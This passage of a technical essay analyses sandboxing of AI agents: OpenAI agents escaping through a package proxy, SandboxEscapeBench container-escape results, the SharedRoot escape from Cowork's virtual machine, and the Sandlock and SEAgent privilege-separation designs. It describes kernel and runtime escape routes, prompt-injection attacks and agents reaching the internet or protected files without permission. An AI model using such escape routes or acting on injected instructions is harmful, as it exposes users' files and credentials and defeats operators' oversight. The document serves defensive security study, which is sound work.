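The simplest way to limit a service is to accept only the requests the sandbox needs. A program installing libraries needs to download files but never to change the package proxy's settings or renew an administrator's token. GitLab recommends blocking the routes for those other requests, which would have removed some of the functions that OpenAI's agents attacked. Similarly, an agent could reach the Docker daemon through a small service that starts only approved containers and never shares the home directory with them. This takes more work than sharing the Docker socket, and the agent will sometimes need a container that nobody planned for.

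Each sandbox should have its own credentials so that an administrator can give it read-only access, trace its requests and revoke its credentials without disrupting other work. Cloudflare goes further by adding credentials to requests only after the requests leave the sandbox. As with Claude Code's masking, code inside the sandbox can't steal the credentials but can still use them, so they should carry as few rights as possible.

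Neither measure helps much if an attacker takes over the service itself, so the service needs its own network limits. GitLab suggests letting a package proxy connect only to the registries it serves. A separate firewall has to enforce this limit, because OpenAI's agents became administrators of Artifactory and could change its configuration. OpenAI now says it will prevent compromised services from altering their own network boundaries. A stricter alternative is a collection of approved packages with no internet connection, but an agent can install only what someone has already added to it.

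Network access can also be temporary. Vercel lets customers open the network while the sandbox installs libraries and close it before running untrusted code. Installation scripts still run with the network open, so they pose the same risk as in the set-up phase of Codex's cloud version.

A package proxy should be fairly easy to monitor because its normal traffic is repetitive. GitLab recommends alerts for long connections, large uploads, repeated requests for packages that don't exist and any attempt to use an administrator's route. GitLab wrote this two weeks before OpenAI's technical report, when the known facts suggested that the agents had escaped within about an hour. OpenAI's report shows that agents first reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May, about six weeks before the July escape, so there was much more time to notice.

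Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and getting online without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the test, and the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. The people who handled the outage in July didn't know how significant the agents' messages were.

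OpenAI had detected some of the activity and let it continue, so better detection alone wouldn't have solved this. Under its new rules, teams that receive a severe alert must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had already studied the attack used in that test, so the result is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar one.

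## Containers and virtual machines: a benchmark and a disclosed escape

A sandbox can cut a process off from Docker and the internet, but the process still needs a kernel. A process-level sandbox or a container uses the host's kernel, so a serious flaw in that kernel can give a confined process control of the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, but this helps only if the host doesn't share too much with it.

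### When the kernel is shared

The kernel records each process's limits, including its user ID, namespaces, seccomp filter and Landlock rules, in its own memory. If a process can make the kernel write to the wrong place, it may be able to change those records or the files they protect. The same kernel enforces namespaces, Landlock and seccomp, so they aren't independent barriers against a kernel flaw. Combining them still makes an attack harder, because a seccomp filter that blocks a system call also keeps an attacker from using any flaw that can be reached only through that call.

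Dirty Pipe, a Linux flaw disclosed in 2022, let a process with read-only access to a file change the copy the kernel held in memory. Processes that open the same file share that copy, so an attacker in a container could alter files the host relied on. A kernel update fixed the flaw.

Containers also depend on a runtime, the program that creates them. Docker uses runc, which normally runs as root on the host. A 2019 flaw let a container overwrite runc, so the attacker's code ran as root the next time someone started a container. In a 2024 flaw, runc left a host directory open when it started the container's program, which could use that directory to reach the host's files. The remedy is to close inherited open files before the untrusted program starts.

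With a virtual machine, taking over the kernel gives the attacker only the guest, the system inside the virtual machine. Let G mean that the attacker takes over the kernel the agent's code runs on, and V that the attacker also gets past the hypervisor. A container's host falls if G happens. A virtual machine's host falls only if

G ∧ V,

meaning that both happen. This assumes that the host hasn't given the guest anything its root user could misuse.

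### A benchmark for container escapes

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures how often language models can break out of containers. Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute released the benchmark in March 2026 and later added results for newer models.

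Each test runs a container inside a virtual machine, which acts as the host and holds a file with a secret string. The model works in the container through a shell, usually as the container's root user, and passes only if it submits the exact string. A model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, so it doesn't endanger the computers running the test.

The model knows that it is in a container and that its task is to escape. It doesn't know which weakness the testers have planted. The 18 scenarios fall into three layers:

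| Layer | Scenarios | Examples of planted weaknesses | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration (software that manages many containers) | 4 | An account with too many rights, flaws in Kubernetes | 2 to 5 |
| Runtime | 8 | Access to Docker's socket, unneeded administrator capabilities, the two runc flaws | 1 to 3 |
| Kernel | 6 | Host processes visible to the container, Dirty Pipe and other kernel flaws | 2 to 5 |

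A security expert rated the difficulty of the scenarios by how long a professional would need, from under ten minutes to about two hours. Two more experts rated the scenarios independently and mostly agreed.

The first round covered nine models, with five runs per scenario and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both escaped in about half their runs. They did very well at levels 1 and 2, where the weaknesses were mostly misconfigurations such as an exposed Docker socket or a writable host folder. Each succeeded 40% of the time at level 3. No model solved any scenario at level 4 or 5.

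Three of the five unsolved scenarios were from the orchestration layer and two were from the kernel layer. The strongest models had already solved some of the other kernel scenarios, so the first round didn't show that the kernel boundary as a whole was secure.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every scenario at least once in five runs, including those where earlier models had scored zero. The table gives the share of all runs that ended in an escape. For the newer models, this share is calculated from the number of failed runs out of 90.

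| Model | Token limit per run | Runs that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | At most 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |

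Marchand and colleagues illustrate the progress by comparing a success rate of 56% for Opus 4.5 with 100% for Mythos Preview. They also give Opus 4.5's rate as 49%, and the difference may be due to 13 runs interrupted by errors. But the 100% is the share of scenarios that Mythos Preview solved at least once, while the 56% is the share of individual runs that succeeded. Measured by individual runs, the rate rose to about 84%, and the newer models also had forty times as many tokens. The improvement is still large, especially as it includes scenarios that every earlier model had failed.

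Mythos Preview broke its own test environment in all 14 of its failed runs. The other new models did so in about half to two-thirds of theirs. Usually the container stopped working, but in 18 runs the virtual machine stopped responding, typically after an attack on its kernel. The benchmark counts these runs as failures because a crash would stop a real attack and might alert somebody. It would also stop everything else on the machine. If a developer ran the same container directly on a Linux laptop, a failed kernel attack could presumably crash the laptop.

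### More tokens, more attempts and better hints

In the first round, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token limit T:

success(T) ≈ a + b log T.

Each tenfold increase in tokens therefore added about the same number of percentage points. This holds for the average over many scenarios, but in a single scenario the model can go from never succeeding to nearly always succeeding once it has enough tokens to finish the necessary work. A failure with a small budget therefore doesn't show that a container is safe.

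Many runs cost about a dollar, which makes repetition cheap. If a model escapes with probability p in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that solves a scenario 40% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. For an operator who runs thousands of agent sessions in the same container design, this number matters more than the success rate of a single run.

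In a further experiment, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 received a hint that named the planted weakness. With budgets under 100,000 tokens, both models escaped much more often with the hint than without it, so finding the weakness seems to take up much of a short run. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5's. An attacker who steers an agent by prompt injection could supply such a hint if they knew how the victim had set up the sandbox.

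GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but it also seems to have been reluctant. It gave up before reaching the token limit in 92% of its failed runs, and it often asked for authorisation or insisted that the task was impossible. An equally skilled model that kept trying might have escaped the container.

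### What the scores mean for a real container

Every scenario contains a known weakness that was deliberately planted. The named flaws date from 2016 to 2024, so the models may have learned about them in training. Nobody was monitoring the containers, and the models had instructions to escape. The scores therefore don't estimate how often an agent would escape a patched, carefully configured container during ordinary work.

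In other respects the benchmark may understate the danger. The models had a simple harness and no web search. The scenarios also didn't require them to discover new flaws, although OpenAI's agents did so in Artifactory. Models can also attempt an escape without being told to. During a security test in 2024, OpenAI's o1 model found a misconfigured Docker service on the machine hosting the test and used it to read protected files.

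While building the benchmark, the team found and closed four unintended escape routes. Two used the default login credentials of the software that managed the virtual machines, and two exploited a different kernel flaw from the planted one. Specialists in sandbox escapes had overlooked these routes, so an ordinary developer setting up a container for an agent will probably overlook something too.

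Operators can avoid misconfigurations by, for example, keeping the Docker socket and unneeded capabilities out of the container. Known flaws require prompt updates, but no update exists for a flaw that nobody has reported yet. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which considers a hypervisor the bare minimum and recommends further container limits inside the virtual machine.

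### gVisor and virtual machines in practice

Large companies that run AI models for customers typically use gVisor or small virtual machines, while many open-source agents and tools for developers' own computers use ordinary Docker containers. SandboxEscapeBench doesn't compare these options, because it excludes hypervisor escapes and has no gVisor scenario. The case that gVisor and virtual machines are stronger boundaries is based on their design and track record.

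On claude.ai, Anthropic combines gVisor with a container that lasts for one session and can't access the user's computer. The main aim is to protect Anthropic's servers and keep customers isolated from one another. An attacker who escaped gVisor would not reach a user's laptop, but Claude also can't work on a folder that stays there. Cowork has to work on such folders, so its isolation must allow access to the user's files.

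Virtual machines also take up disk space and memory. davidellett, in *[BUG] Claude Desktop spawns 1.8 GB Hyper-V VM on every launch*, complained to Anthropic that the Windows app started a virtual machine even for someone who only wanted to chat. This is one user's experience. Starting the machine only when a task needs it would avoid much of the overhead, and a process-level sandbox has almost nothing to start.

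### Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Cowork because most Cowork users aren't developers and can't be expected to judge a shell command, so the limits couldn't depend on their judgment. Cowork uses Apple's Virtualization framework on macOS and Microsoft's equivalent on Windows.

In the original design, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine as an ordinary Linux user. No process outside the virtual machine could grant exceptions, so prompt injection could not trick one into doing so. The user's login credentials stayed in the host's keychain, and the guest received a single-session token that Anthropic could revoke separately. The host shared the user's chosen folder and Cowork's `.claude` folder. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that "nothing else on the host is visible".

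Anthropic later moved the agent loop to the host and says this had minimal effect on security, because code the agent executes still runs inside the virtual machine. The code does still run there, but the harness now handles the model's output and tool results on the host. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the harness would start with the user's rights on the host, rather than inside the virtual machine as in the original design.

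Companies' security software can't see inside the virtual machine, so Anthropic lets administrators export event logs, but it concedes that this isn't live monitoring. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, the exported logs leave out prompts and tool names by default. Cowork's activity also doesn't appear in Anthropic's audit logs, Compliance API or data exports, even for Enterprise customers.

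A company could partly make up for this by monitoring the files and network connections that the virtual machine uses on the host. Those records would show that something in the guest had opened a file, but probably not which command opened it or why.

### The whole disk behind one account

On 23 July 2026, Accomplish AI disclosed SharedRoot, an escape from Cowork on macOS. Its researchers connected one folder to a new session and sent the agent a short message. The agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac without any permission prompt. It could reach whatever the logged-in user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

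The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) quotes Oren Yomtov, one of the researchers, on how the escape was possible. The host shared its entire filesystem with the virtual machine, with read and write access. Inside the virtual machine, only the root user could see the share. The agent's commands ran under a temporary account that had no administrator rights and could see only the connected folders.

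The agent was therefore limited to one folder, rather than the whole disk, only while the guest's kernel kept the agent's account separate from root. CVE-2026-46331, a flaw in the kernel's networking code, let the agent become root. Like Dirty Pipe, it allowed changes to the shared copies of files that the kernel keeps in memory. An ordinary account normally can't reach the flawed code, but it could by creating its own user namespace.

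In the earlier notation, Cowork was supposed to require G ∧ V for an attacker to reach the rest of the user's files. The shared disk reduced this to G. The virtual machine still had a separate kernel, but it protected the files on the Mac only about as well as a container would.

Anthropic's statement that nothing else was visible described the first version of Cowork and may have been correct for it, since the reports on SharedRoot don't establish when Anthropic began to share the whole disk. In the version Accomplish AI tested, the statement was correct only from the agent's ordinary account. Willison, an independent developer, had reasonably inferred from a folder path in a Cowork session that Cowork mounted only the files a user had granted access to. An ordinary session couldn't have revealed a share that only root could see.

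Anthropic had planned for an agent becoming root in the guest. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms it lists operate outside the guest's kernel, so they should still work if this happens. Anthropic deliberately kept the other four simple because it relied on those two. SharedRoot shows that the limit on which folders the agent could use wasn't fully enforced from outside the guest's kernel, although this limit mattered most to someone with private files on the same Mac.

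Accomplish AI estimates that about 500,000 people were running local Cowork sessions on Macs. Its demonstration shows what the agent could do, but it's unclear how much of the attack the agent devised itself, because the news reports don't quote the message the researchers sent. The reports also don't describe any attacks by anyone else.

Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read the user's SSH keys by default, but reading them from Cowork took a kernel exploit. However, SharedRoot also allowed writing outside the workspace, which Claude Code's sandbox blocks. Cowork's users also had more reason to believe that their other files were protected.

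### Patching the kernel or sharing less

Anthropic closed Accomplish AI's report as "informative" without issuing a direct fix. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026), this was because SharedRoot depended on a flaw in Linux, not in Cowork, and adopting the Linux fix would solve it.

Updating the kernel stops this attack, but the next flaw that lets an ordinary account become root would expose the whole disk again. Yomtov argues that such flaws appear regularly in the same part of Linux, and that a fix may take some time to reach a product's virtual machine. Anthropic's design assumed that an agent might become root, so a flaw in the guest's kernel shouldn't have been enough to expose the host.

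The remedies that The Hacker News reports work at three points:

- **Make it harder to become root.** The guest could forbid ordinary accounts to create user namespaces, stop loading kernel components on demand and use a stricter seccomp filter. This would put many kernel flaws out of reach, but some programs, such as browsers, need user namespaces.
- **Give root less to reach.** The host could share only the connected folders. Sharing the whole disk as read-only would stop the agent from changing files but would still expose SSH keys.
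- **Confine the program that manages the shares.** This program, `coworkd`, runs as root and could start other programs that the agent's account had altered. Running it with a protected view of the system's files would stop it from acting as a trusted helper for the agent.

Sharing only the connected folders is the most important of these because it doesn't depend on the guest's kernel. The host would have to change what it shares whenever a user connects another folder, which may be why Anthropic shared everything at once. That inconvenience seems small for a product whose main promise is that the user chooses what the agent can reach.

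gVisor inside the virtual machine would also probably have prevented SharedRoot, because the agent's commands would have had no direct way to reach the flawed networking code. But some programs might not work with it, and a flaw in gVisor could expose the whole disk if the host still shared it.

The latest version of Cowork runs tasks in the cloud by default. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* notes that this avoids the problem, but that people who choose to run tasks locally are still exposed unless they harden the configuration themselves. Few office workers will know how to change a Linux kernel's settings inside an app's virtual machine. Cloud execution removes the shared disk, but it presumably requires sending the files a task needs to Anthropic's servers, which some companies won't allow.

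### A separate report on Windows

Earlier in July, the security company Armadin described two weaknesses in Cowork for Windows. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that both involved the service that runs commands in the virtual machine.

Cowork normally creates a new account without administrator rights for each command. A program on the Windows host could instead make the service run a command as any existing account in the virtual machine, including root. The command could then escape the smaller sandbox around it and use the rest of the virtual machine. The program could also replace the list of approved internet domains with one that allowed every domain. Armadin confirmed the attack in version 1.9255.2.0 of the Claude Desktop app.

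Anthropic doesn't consider this a security issue, because the attacker must already be running code on the host. This answer is more convincing than Anthropic's response to SharedRoot. Armadin's attack goes from the host into the virtual machine, and code already running as the user can normally read the user's files and use the internet without Cowork's help.

The attacker could still hide inside the virtual machine, where the company's security software can't monitor activity. That software might detect a suspicious program reading documents or contacting an unknown server on the host, but not if the program did the same things as root in the guest.

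The service let the program that sent a request choose both the account and the network policy. To fix this, the service could check that requests come from Cowork and take both settings from a policy that the caller can't change. An attacker who had taken over Cowork would still pass the check, so the unchangeable policy matters more.

### Did the standard components hold?

In May 2026 Anthropic advised other developers to be wary of components they build themselves, because hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp had held up in its products but its own network proxy had not. The July reports provide new cases for testing that advice.

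| Component | Origin | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's hypervisor | Standard | No reported flaw |
| Linux kernel in the guest | Standard | A flaw let the agent become root |
| seccomp in the guest | Standard mechanism with a filter chosen for Cowork | The filter let the attack through |
| Sharing of the Mac's disk | Chosen for Cowork | Exposed every file the user could access |
| Windows service for running commands | Built for Cowork | Let callers choose the account and network policy |

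The escape supports the advice about custom work. Apple's hypervisor worked as configured, but Cowork had configured it to share the whole disk, so a flaw inside the virtual machine allowed an escape from it.

The confidence in standard components is less well supported. The Linux kernel failed, and although it wasn't on Anthropic's list of dependable parts, it is as standard and heavily tested as anything on the list. Anthropic's summary praised container runtimes, and one of them, runc, has had serious flaws, although there is no report of them affecting Anthropic's products. A component as large as the kernel can still fail several times a year, even if its record is better than that of anything a company could build itself.

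Cowork's seccomp filter doesn't fit neatly into either category. Seccomp enforced the filter correctly, but the filter allowed too much. Someone still has to configure every standard component, and in SandboxEscapeBench, models exploited configuration mistakes more easily than any other weakness.

Asking what an attacker gains when each component fails is more useful to a designer than asking whether the component is standard. In Cowork, an attacker who compromised the guest's kernel could reach every file the user could access, and presumably also control the proxy that Anthropic added after the approved-domain leak. If Cowork shared only the chosen folders with the guest and enforced the network rules on the host, an agent that compromised the kernel would gain little.

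## Research systems that divide an agent's privileges

Plugins or job steps that share a sandbox have each other's rights. Most shipped products apply one policy to every command in a session, so a step that reads untrusted text has the same rights as a step that handles a password.

Suppose a developer who maintains a library asks an agent to read a web page about a change in some other software, edit the library's code to match, and publish the new version as a package.

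| Step | Files | Network | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the web page | None of the developer's | The site with the page | None |
| Edit and test the code | Read and write the project | None | None |
| Publish the package | Read the finished package | The package registry | Publishing token |

No single step needs everything in the table, but a sandbox for the whole session has to allow all of it. The agent therefore already has the token and a connection to the registry when it reads the page. If the page contains a prompt injection, the agent could publish malicious code to everyone who uses the library.

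Two research designs from 2026 try to divide an agent's privileges. Sandlock runs the processes for each step in a separate sandbox. SEAgent checks each tool call against a record of where the agent's information came from, without sandboxing the processes.

### How Sandlock confines each stage

Wang and Zheng (2026) describe *Sandlock*, a Linux sandbox for agents on developers' own machines. They assume the confined process may run an attacker's code or read an attacker's data. They trust the host's kernel, the agent's harness and Sandlock's supervisor, a process that runs outside the sandbox.

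Sandlock needs no administrator rights, containers or namespaces. It divides the work according to when it can make each decision:

- **Before the command starts:** Sandlock turns fixed limits, such as which folders a command may write to, into Landlock rules and a seccomp filter. The kernel then enforces them by itself.
- **While the command runs:** Some decisions depend on details that only appear later, such as the address a program wants to contact. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and passes it to the supervisor, which can allow it, refuse it or carry it out on the program's behalf.

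A program could try to change the address in memory after the supervisor checks it. To prevent this, the supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and uses that copy to make the connection. It also looks up each permitted hostname only once, at the start, so an attacker can't later point the name to a different address.

Sandlock refuses to run on a kernel that supports less than version 6 of Landlock.

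A developer separates the steps of a job by defining stages connected by pipes, which carry one program's output to the next. In Wang and Zheng's example, one stage reads a private data file and passes the text to a second stage, which converts it to capital letters but can't open the folder that holds the file.

Wang and Zheng point out two limits of Sandlock. It doesn't control what travels through a pipe, so a compromised stage can still send misleading data to the next one. It also enforces whatever division of privileges the developer has chosen, even one that gives a stage too many privileges.

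### Tightening the policy during a run

Installing a project's libraries requires network access, but running its tests usually doesn't. The harness can register a function, `policy_fn`, which Sandlock calls when the confined process does certain things, such as starting a program or opening a connection. The process waits for the function's result. When the test program starts, the function can remove network access for the rest of the run.

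The function can read a new program's name and arguments, but Wang and Zheng warn against using these to block dangerous programs, since an attacker can rename a program or write another that does the same thing. They treat the arguments as a clue that the job has entered a new phase. The file and network limits still have to contain the code.

As with Vercel Sandbox, a malicious installation script can still send data out before the policy tightens. Wang and Zheng also don't discuss what happens to connections that are already open when the function removes network access, which a policy author would need to know.

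### What Wang and Zheng measured

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks on Sandlock, and all gave the expected result. For example, Sandlock blocked reads and writes outside the permitted folders, refused a connection to an unlisted host and stopped one stage from reading another's private folder. The checks involved no language model or prompt injection, so the claim that separate stages would contain a hijacked agent rests on the design and hasn't been tested with an actual agent.

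None of the ten checks involved Docker's socket. Version 6 of Landlock can't restrict sockets that appear as files, so the supervisor would have to refuse connections to it.

Speed matters because an agent may start dozens of short commands a minute. On the researchers' workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup time. Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same trivial command. The database server Redis ran about as fast in Sandlock as without a sandbox, and at about 76% of that speed in Docker.

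The Redis test used only fixed rules. When the supervisor handled network messages, a typical round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. The added delay would hardly slow an agent, since a model call takes at least a tenth of a second.

Sandlock doesn't protect against flaws in the host's kernel, attackers who already have elevated rights on the machine or programs that deliberately exhaust the kernel's resources. Wang and Zheng recommend small virtual machines for services that run hostile code from many customers. Their comparison with Docker may favour their own project. A conference listing identifies Wang as founder and chief executive of Multikernel Technologies, which publishes Sandlock's code (Wang, 2026).

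### How SEAgent tracks information

SEAgent, published in January 2026, uses a broader definition of privilege escalation. Its developers count any action that exceeds the least privilege needed for the user's intended task, even if no policy forbids it. They distinguish five routes:

- A malicious user gives the agent harmful instructions.
- A tool returns text containing a prompt injection.
- An attacker plants instructions in a database that the agent searches for background information.
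- The user installs an untrusted agent, which misuses its tools.
- An agent persuades a more privileged agent to act for it, making that agent a confused deputy.

In the developers' example of a confused deputy, a user installs a web-search agent from a stranger. The agent has no access to the front door, but it messages the user's smart-lock agent to ask it to open the door, and the smart-lock agent does so.

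SEAgent records such exchanges in a graph whose nodes are users, agents, tools and databases. An arrow shows that information passed from one node to another. Each tool has five labels, which describe where it acts, whether it reads, writes or executes, how much harm it could do, whether its output may be private and whether that output is trustworthy.

Before a tool call runs, SEAgent compares the graph with a list of rules. Each rule contains an action (allow, deny or ask the user), a path to look for in the graph and conditions on the labels along that path. The main rule against prompt injection denies a call to tool B if information from tool A has reached the agent calling B and

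external(A) ∧ unfiltered(A) ∧ action(B) ∈ {write, execute} ∧ sensitivity(B) ∈ {moderate, high}.

After the agent reads unchecked material from an outside service, it can't use any tool that changes or runs something and could cause more than minor harm.

SEAgent tries the most specific rules first and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it allows the call, which is the opposite of Landlock's default.

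SEAgent clears the graph and the agent's context after each round (one user request and the actions that follow it). Otherwise, an earlier web search could block a later, unrelated request. If a new request depends on earlier material, a second model selects the relevant items, and SEAgent restores them along with their place in the graph.

### Rules a program can't change for itself

SEAgent's developers call it mandatory access control, a term from operating systems. Under ordinary Unix permissions, a file's owner decides who may use it, and any program running as that owner can change those permissions. Under a mandatory system such as SELinux, an administrator sets rules that apply to the owner's programs too. The structure of SEAgent's rules comes from SELinux.

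Landlock falls between these arrangements, because a process chooses its own permanent restrictions, which add to any the administrator has set. Salaün designed it this way partly because administrators' policies, written separately from the programs they cover, tend to allow too much. With Landlock, a program's developers can maintain its policy alongside the code.

| | Who sets the rules | Can the restricted program loosen them? |
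|---|---|---|
| Unix file permissions | The file's owner | Yes, if it runs as the owner |
| Landlock | The process itself, or its launcher | No |
| SELinux | The administrator | No |
| SEAgent | Whoever deploys the agent | The model can't, but the user can add exceptions |

SEAgent's rules constrain the model only if it can't edit them. If a shell command could write to the files that hold the rules, a prompt injection could remove a rule the way attackers planted hooks in settings files. A real deployment would therefore probably need an operating-system sandbox to protect SEAgent.

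### SEAgent's results

The developers compared SEAgent with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs tools in separate compartments, using two collections of simulated attacks. In AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against the undefended agent, 0.82% against IsolateGPT and never against SEAgent. In an extended version of InjecAgent, the success rate against the undefended agent ranged from about 7% to 80% depending on the kind of attack, and again no attacks succeeded against SEAgent.

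SEAgent blocked the calls the model made when following injected instructions, but it didn't make the model less likely to follow them. In InjecAgent's tests of stealing financial data, the undefended agent leaked the data in 46% of cases, and SEAgent's rules intervened at a similar rate, 50%.

The zeros depend on correct labels and on rules that match the attacks. The developers wrote four rules for the kinds of attack they had identified, and a person corrected the labels in advance. They don't report attacks designed to get around those rules. They had no large benchmark for untrusted agents or confused deputies, and demonstrated the defence against these on the smart-lock example.

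With its memory feature off, SEAgent completed the 214 ordinary tasks in API-Bank about as accurately as the undefended agent and raised two false alarms.

With memory on, average accuracy was 68%, compared with 73% for the undefended agent, a difference the developers call modest. On tasks that needed exactly two tools, accuracy fell from 74% to 50%. The memory feature also used about a third more tokens, and tasks with one or two tools took nearly six seconds instead of about two.

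In a test with several cooperating agents, SEAgent achieved slightly to moderately more of the users' goals than an undefended system and used fewer tokens. However, the developers did not apply labels or enforce rules in this test, so it shows the effect of SEAgent's memory and the time its checks took (a few milliseconds), but not how often its rules would interrupt legitimate work.

### Publishing the package with both systems

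With Sandlock, the developer could run each step of the three-step example in its own stage. The stage that downloads the web page wouldn't have the publishing token, even if the page contained instructions to steal it. The editing stage would have neither the token nor network access.

The page's text still reaches the editing stage, where the model may follow a hidden instruction and add malicious code. The last stage then publishes that code with the real token. Some package managers also run scripts from the project before publishing, and the editing stage could have changed those scripts. The developer should therefore build the package in the editing stage and give the publishing stage only the finished file.

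Sandlock confines the processes in each stage, but the model that chooses the commands may run outside every stage. If the same model reads the page and controls the publishing stage, text on the page can still cause it to publish something. Wang and Zheng expect developers to combine Sandlock with designs that use separate models, so that the model reading untrusted text can't choose which tools to run.

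That arrangement has a weakness too, which the SEAgent paper demonstrates with an attack on CaMeL, a system of this kind. A user asked CaMeL to let their daughter into the house, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker's text in the message replaced the ID, so CaMeL followed the correct plan but gave the wrong person access.

SEAgent would handle the package differently. Once the agent had read the web page, the main rule would deny the attempt to publish. It would probably deny the honest edit as well, since changing code can cause more than minor harm. To get the job done, the developer could add an exception for edits and a rule that asks before publishing:

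```
Goal ask
Path tool:$A -> * -> tool:publish_package
Rule A.integrity=="UNFILTERED"
```

This would work fairly well if editing and publishing were separate tools. But coding agents do much of their work through a shell, which SEAgent labels as a single, highly sensitive tool, so the main rule would stop the agent from running the tests after reading the page. An exception for the whole shell would let the agent publish with a shell command. SEAgent's rules can also examine a tool's arguments, but using a shell command's text to decide whether it is safe has all the problems that Codex had with Git.

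| | One sandbox for the session | Sandlock with three stages | SEAgent's main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page gets the agent to leak the token | Possible | Blocked if only the publishing stage has it | Blocked if the agent uses a tool the rule covers |
| The page gets malicious code into the package | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| The honest job finishes | Yes | Yes | Only with exceptions |

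The last column assumes that the agent reads the page with a web tool. If the agent downloaded the same page with a shell command, SEAgent's main rule wouldn't apply, because that rule covers only outside services and SEAgent's developers label the shell's output as untrustworthy but local.

### Who writes the policy

Sandlock leaves the division into stages to the agent's developer. SEAgent's developers would like each tool's makers to label it, since they know what it does. In the SEAgent tests, a model suggested labels for 80 tools and people checked them. Agreement was high overall, but lower on how much harm a tool could do. For example, the model rated a tool for opening web pages as low risk, although the tool could take the user to a phishing site.

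If a Sandlock stage lacks a permission, the step fails and the developer finds out, but excess permissions go unnoticed until somebody abuses them. In SEAgent, a missing rule also goes unnoticed, because SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches. *SPA* (2026), which proposes another way to track information in agents, warns that detailed policies for individual tools make security depend on every policy being correct and complete.

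False alarms create pressure to weaken the policy. Both of SEAgent's false alarms occurred when the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The developers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, and under their own labelling instructions material from public channels counts as unfiltered. Users can also choose to always allow a pattern that has triggered a SEAgent prompt, which is risky if they approve these prompts as readily as they approve shell commands.

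Rules that follow information can block more and more work as a job goes on. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied this problem, called label creep. In their simulation, an agent that has received sensitive information counts as sensitive from then on. They measured the loss as

L = (tool calls that introduce or run under a high-sensitivity label) / (all tool calls).

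The simulation used no language models and didn't measure whether jobs succeeded. In it, direct connections between agents reduced the spread because fewer agents handled information meant for others. Confining sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. Neither measure eliminated the loss, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a controlled way to remove labels.

SEAgent starts fresh after each round, which should limit label creep but can also lose track of information. Its graph doesn't include files. Suppose the agent reads the hostile page and edits the code in one round, with the developer's permission, and the developer asks it to publish the package in the next. If the memory model doesn't select the page as relevant, nothing in the graph connects the page to the package.

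### Altered files and trusted helpers

Neither team tested an attack through a trusted helper, such as the Python extension in Cursor that ran an interpreter the agent had altered.

If Sandlock's policy allowed writing to the virtual environment, the agent could still have changed the interpreter. The extension would then have run the altered program outside Sandlock, with the user's full rights. However, Sandlock can hold a command's file changes in a separate layer until the harness accepts or discards them, so the extension couldn't have found the altered interpreter in the real workspace before then. This would have helped only if somebody noticed the change before accepting it. Cursor could also have started the interpreter inside Sandlock, which would have limited the damage even if nobody noticed the change.

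SEAgent might have blocked the change if the instruction came from a web page and the agent used a labelled file-writing tool. If a library's installation script made the change, SEAgent would have recorded only the shell command that started the installation. Cursor's extension would not have appeared in the graph, because the editor started the interpreter without a tool call.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that confining processes can cover actions that checks on tool calls miss. A harness could use both methods, with SEAgent controlling whether a web page may influence a publishing request and Sandlock limiting what the publishing program can reach.
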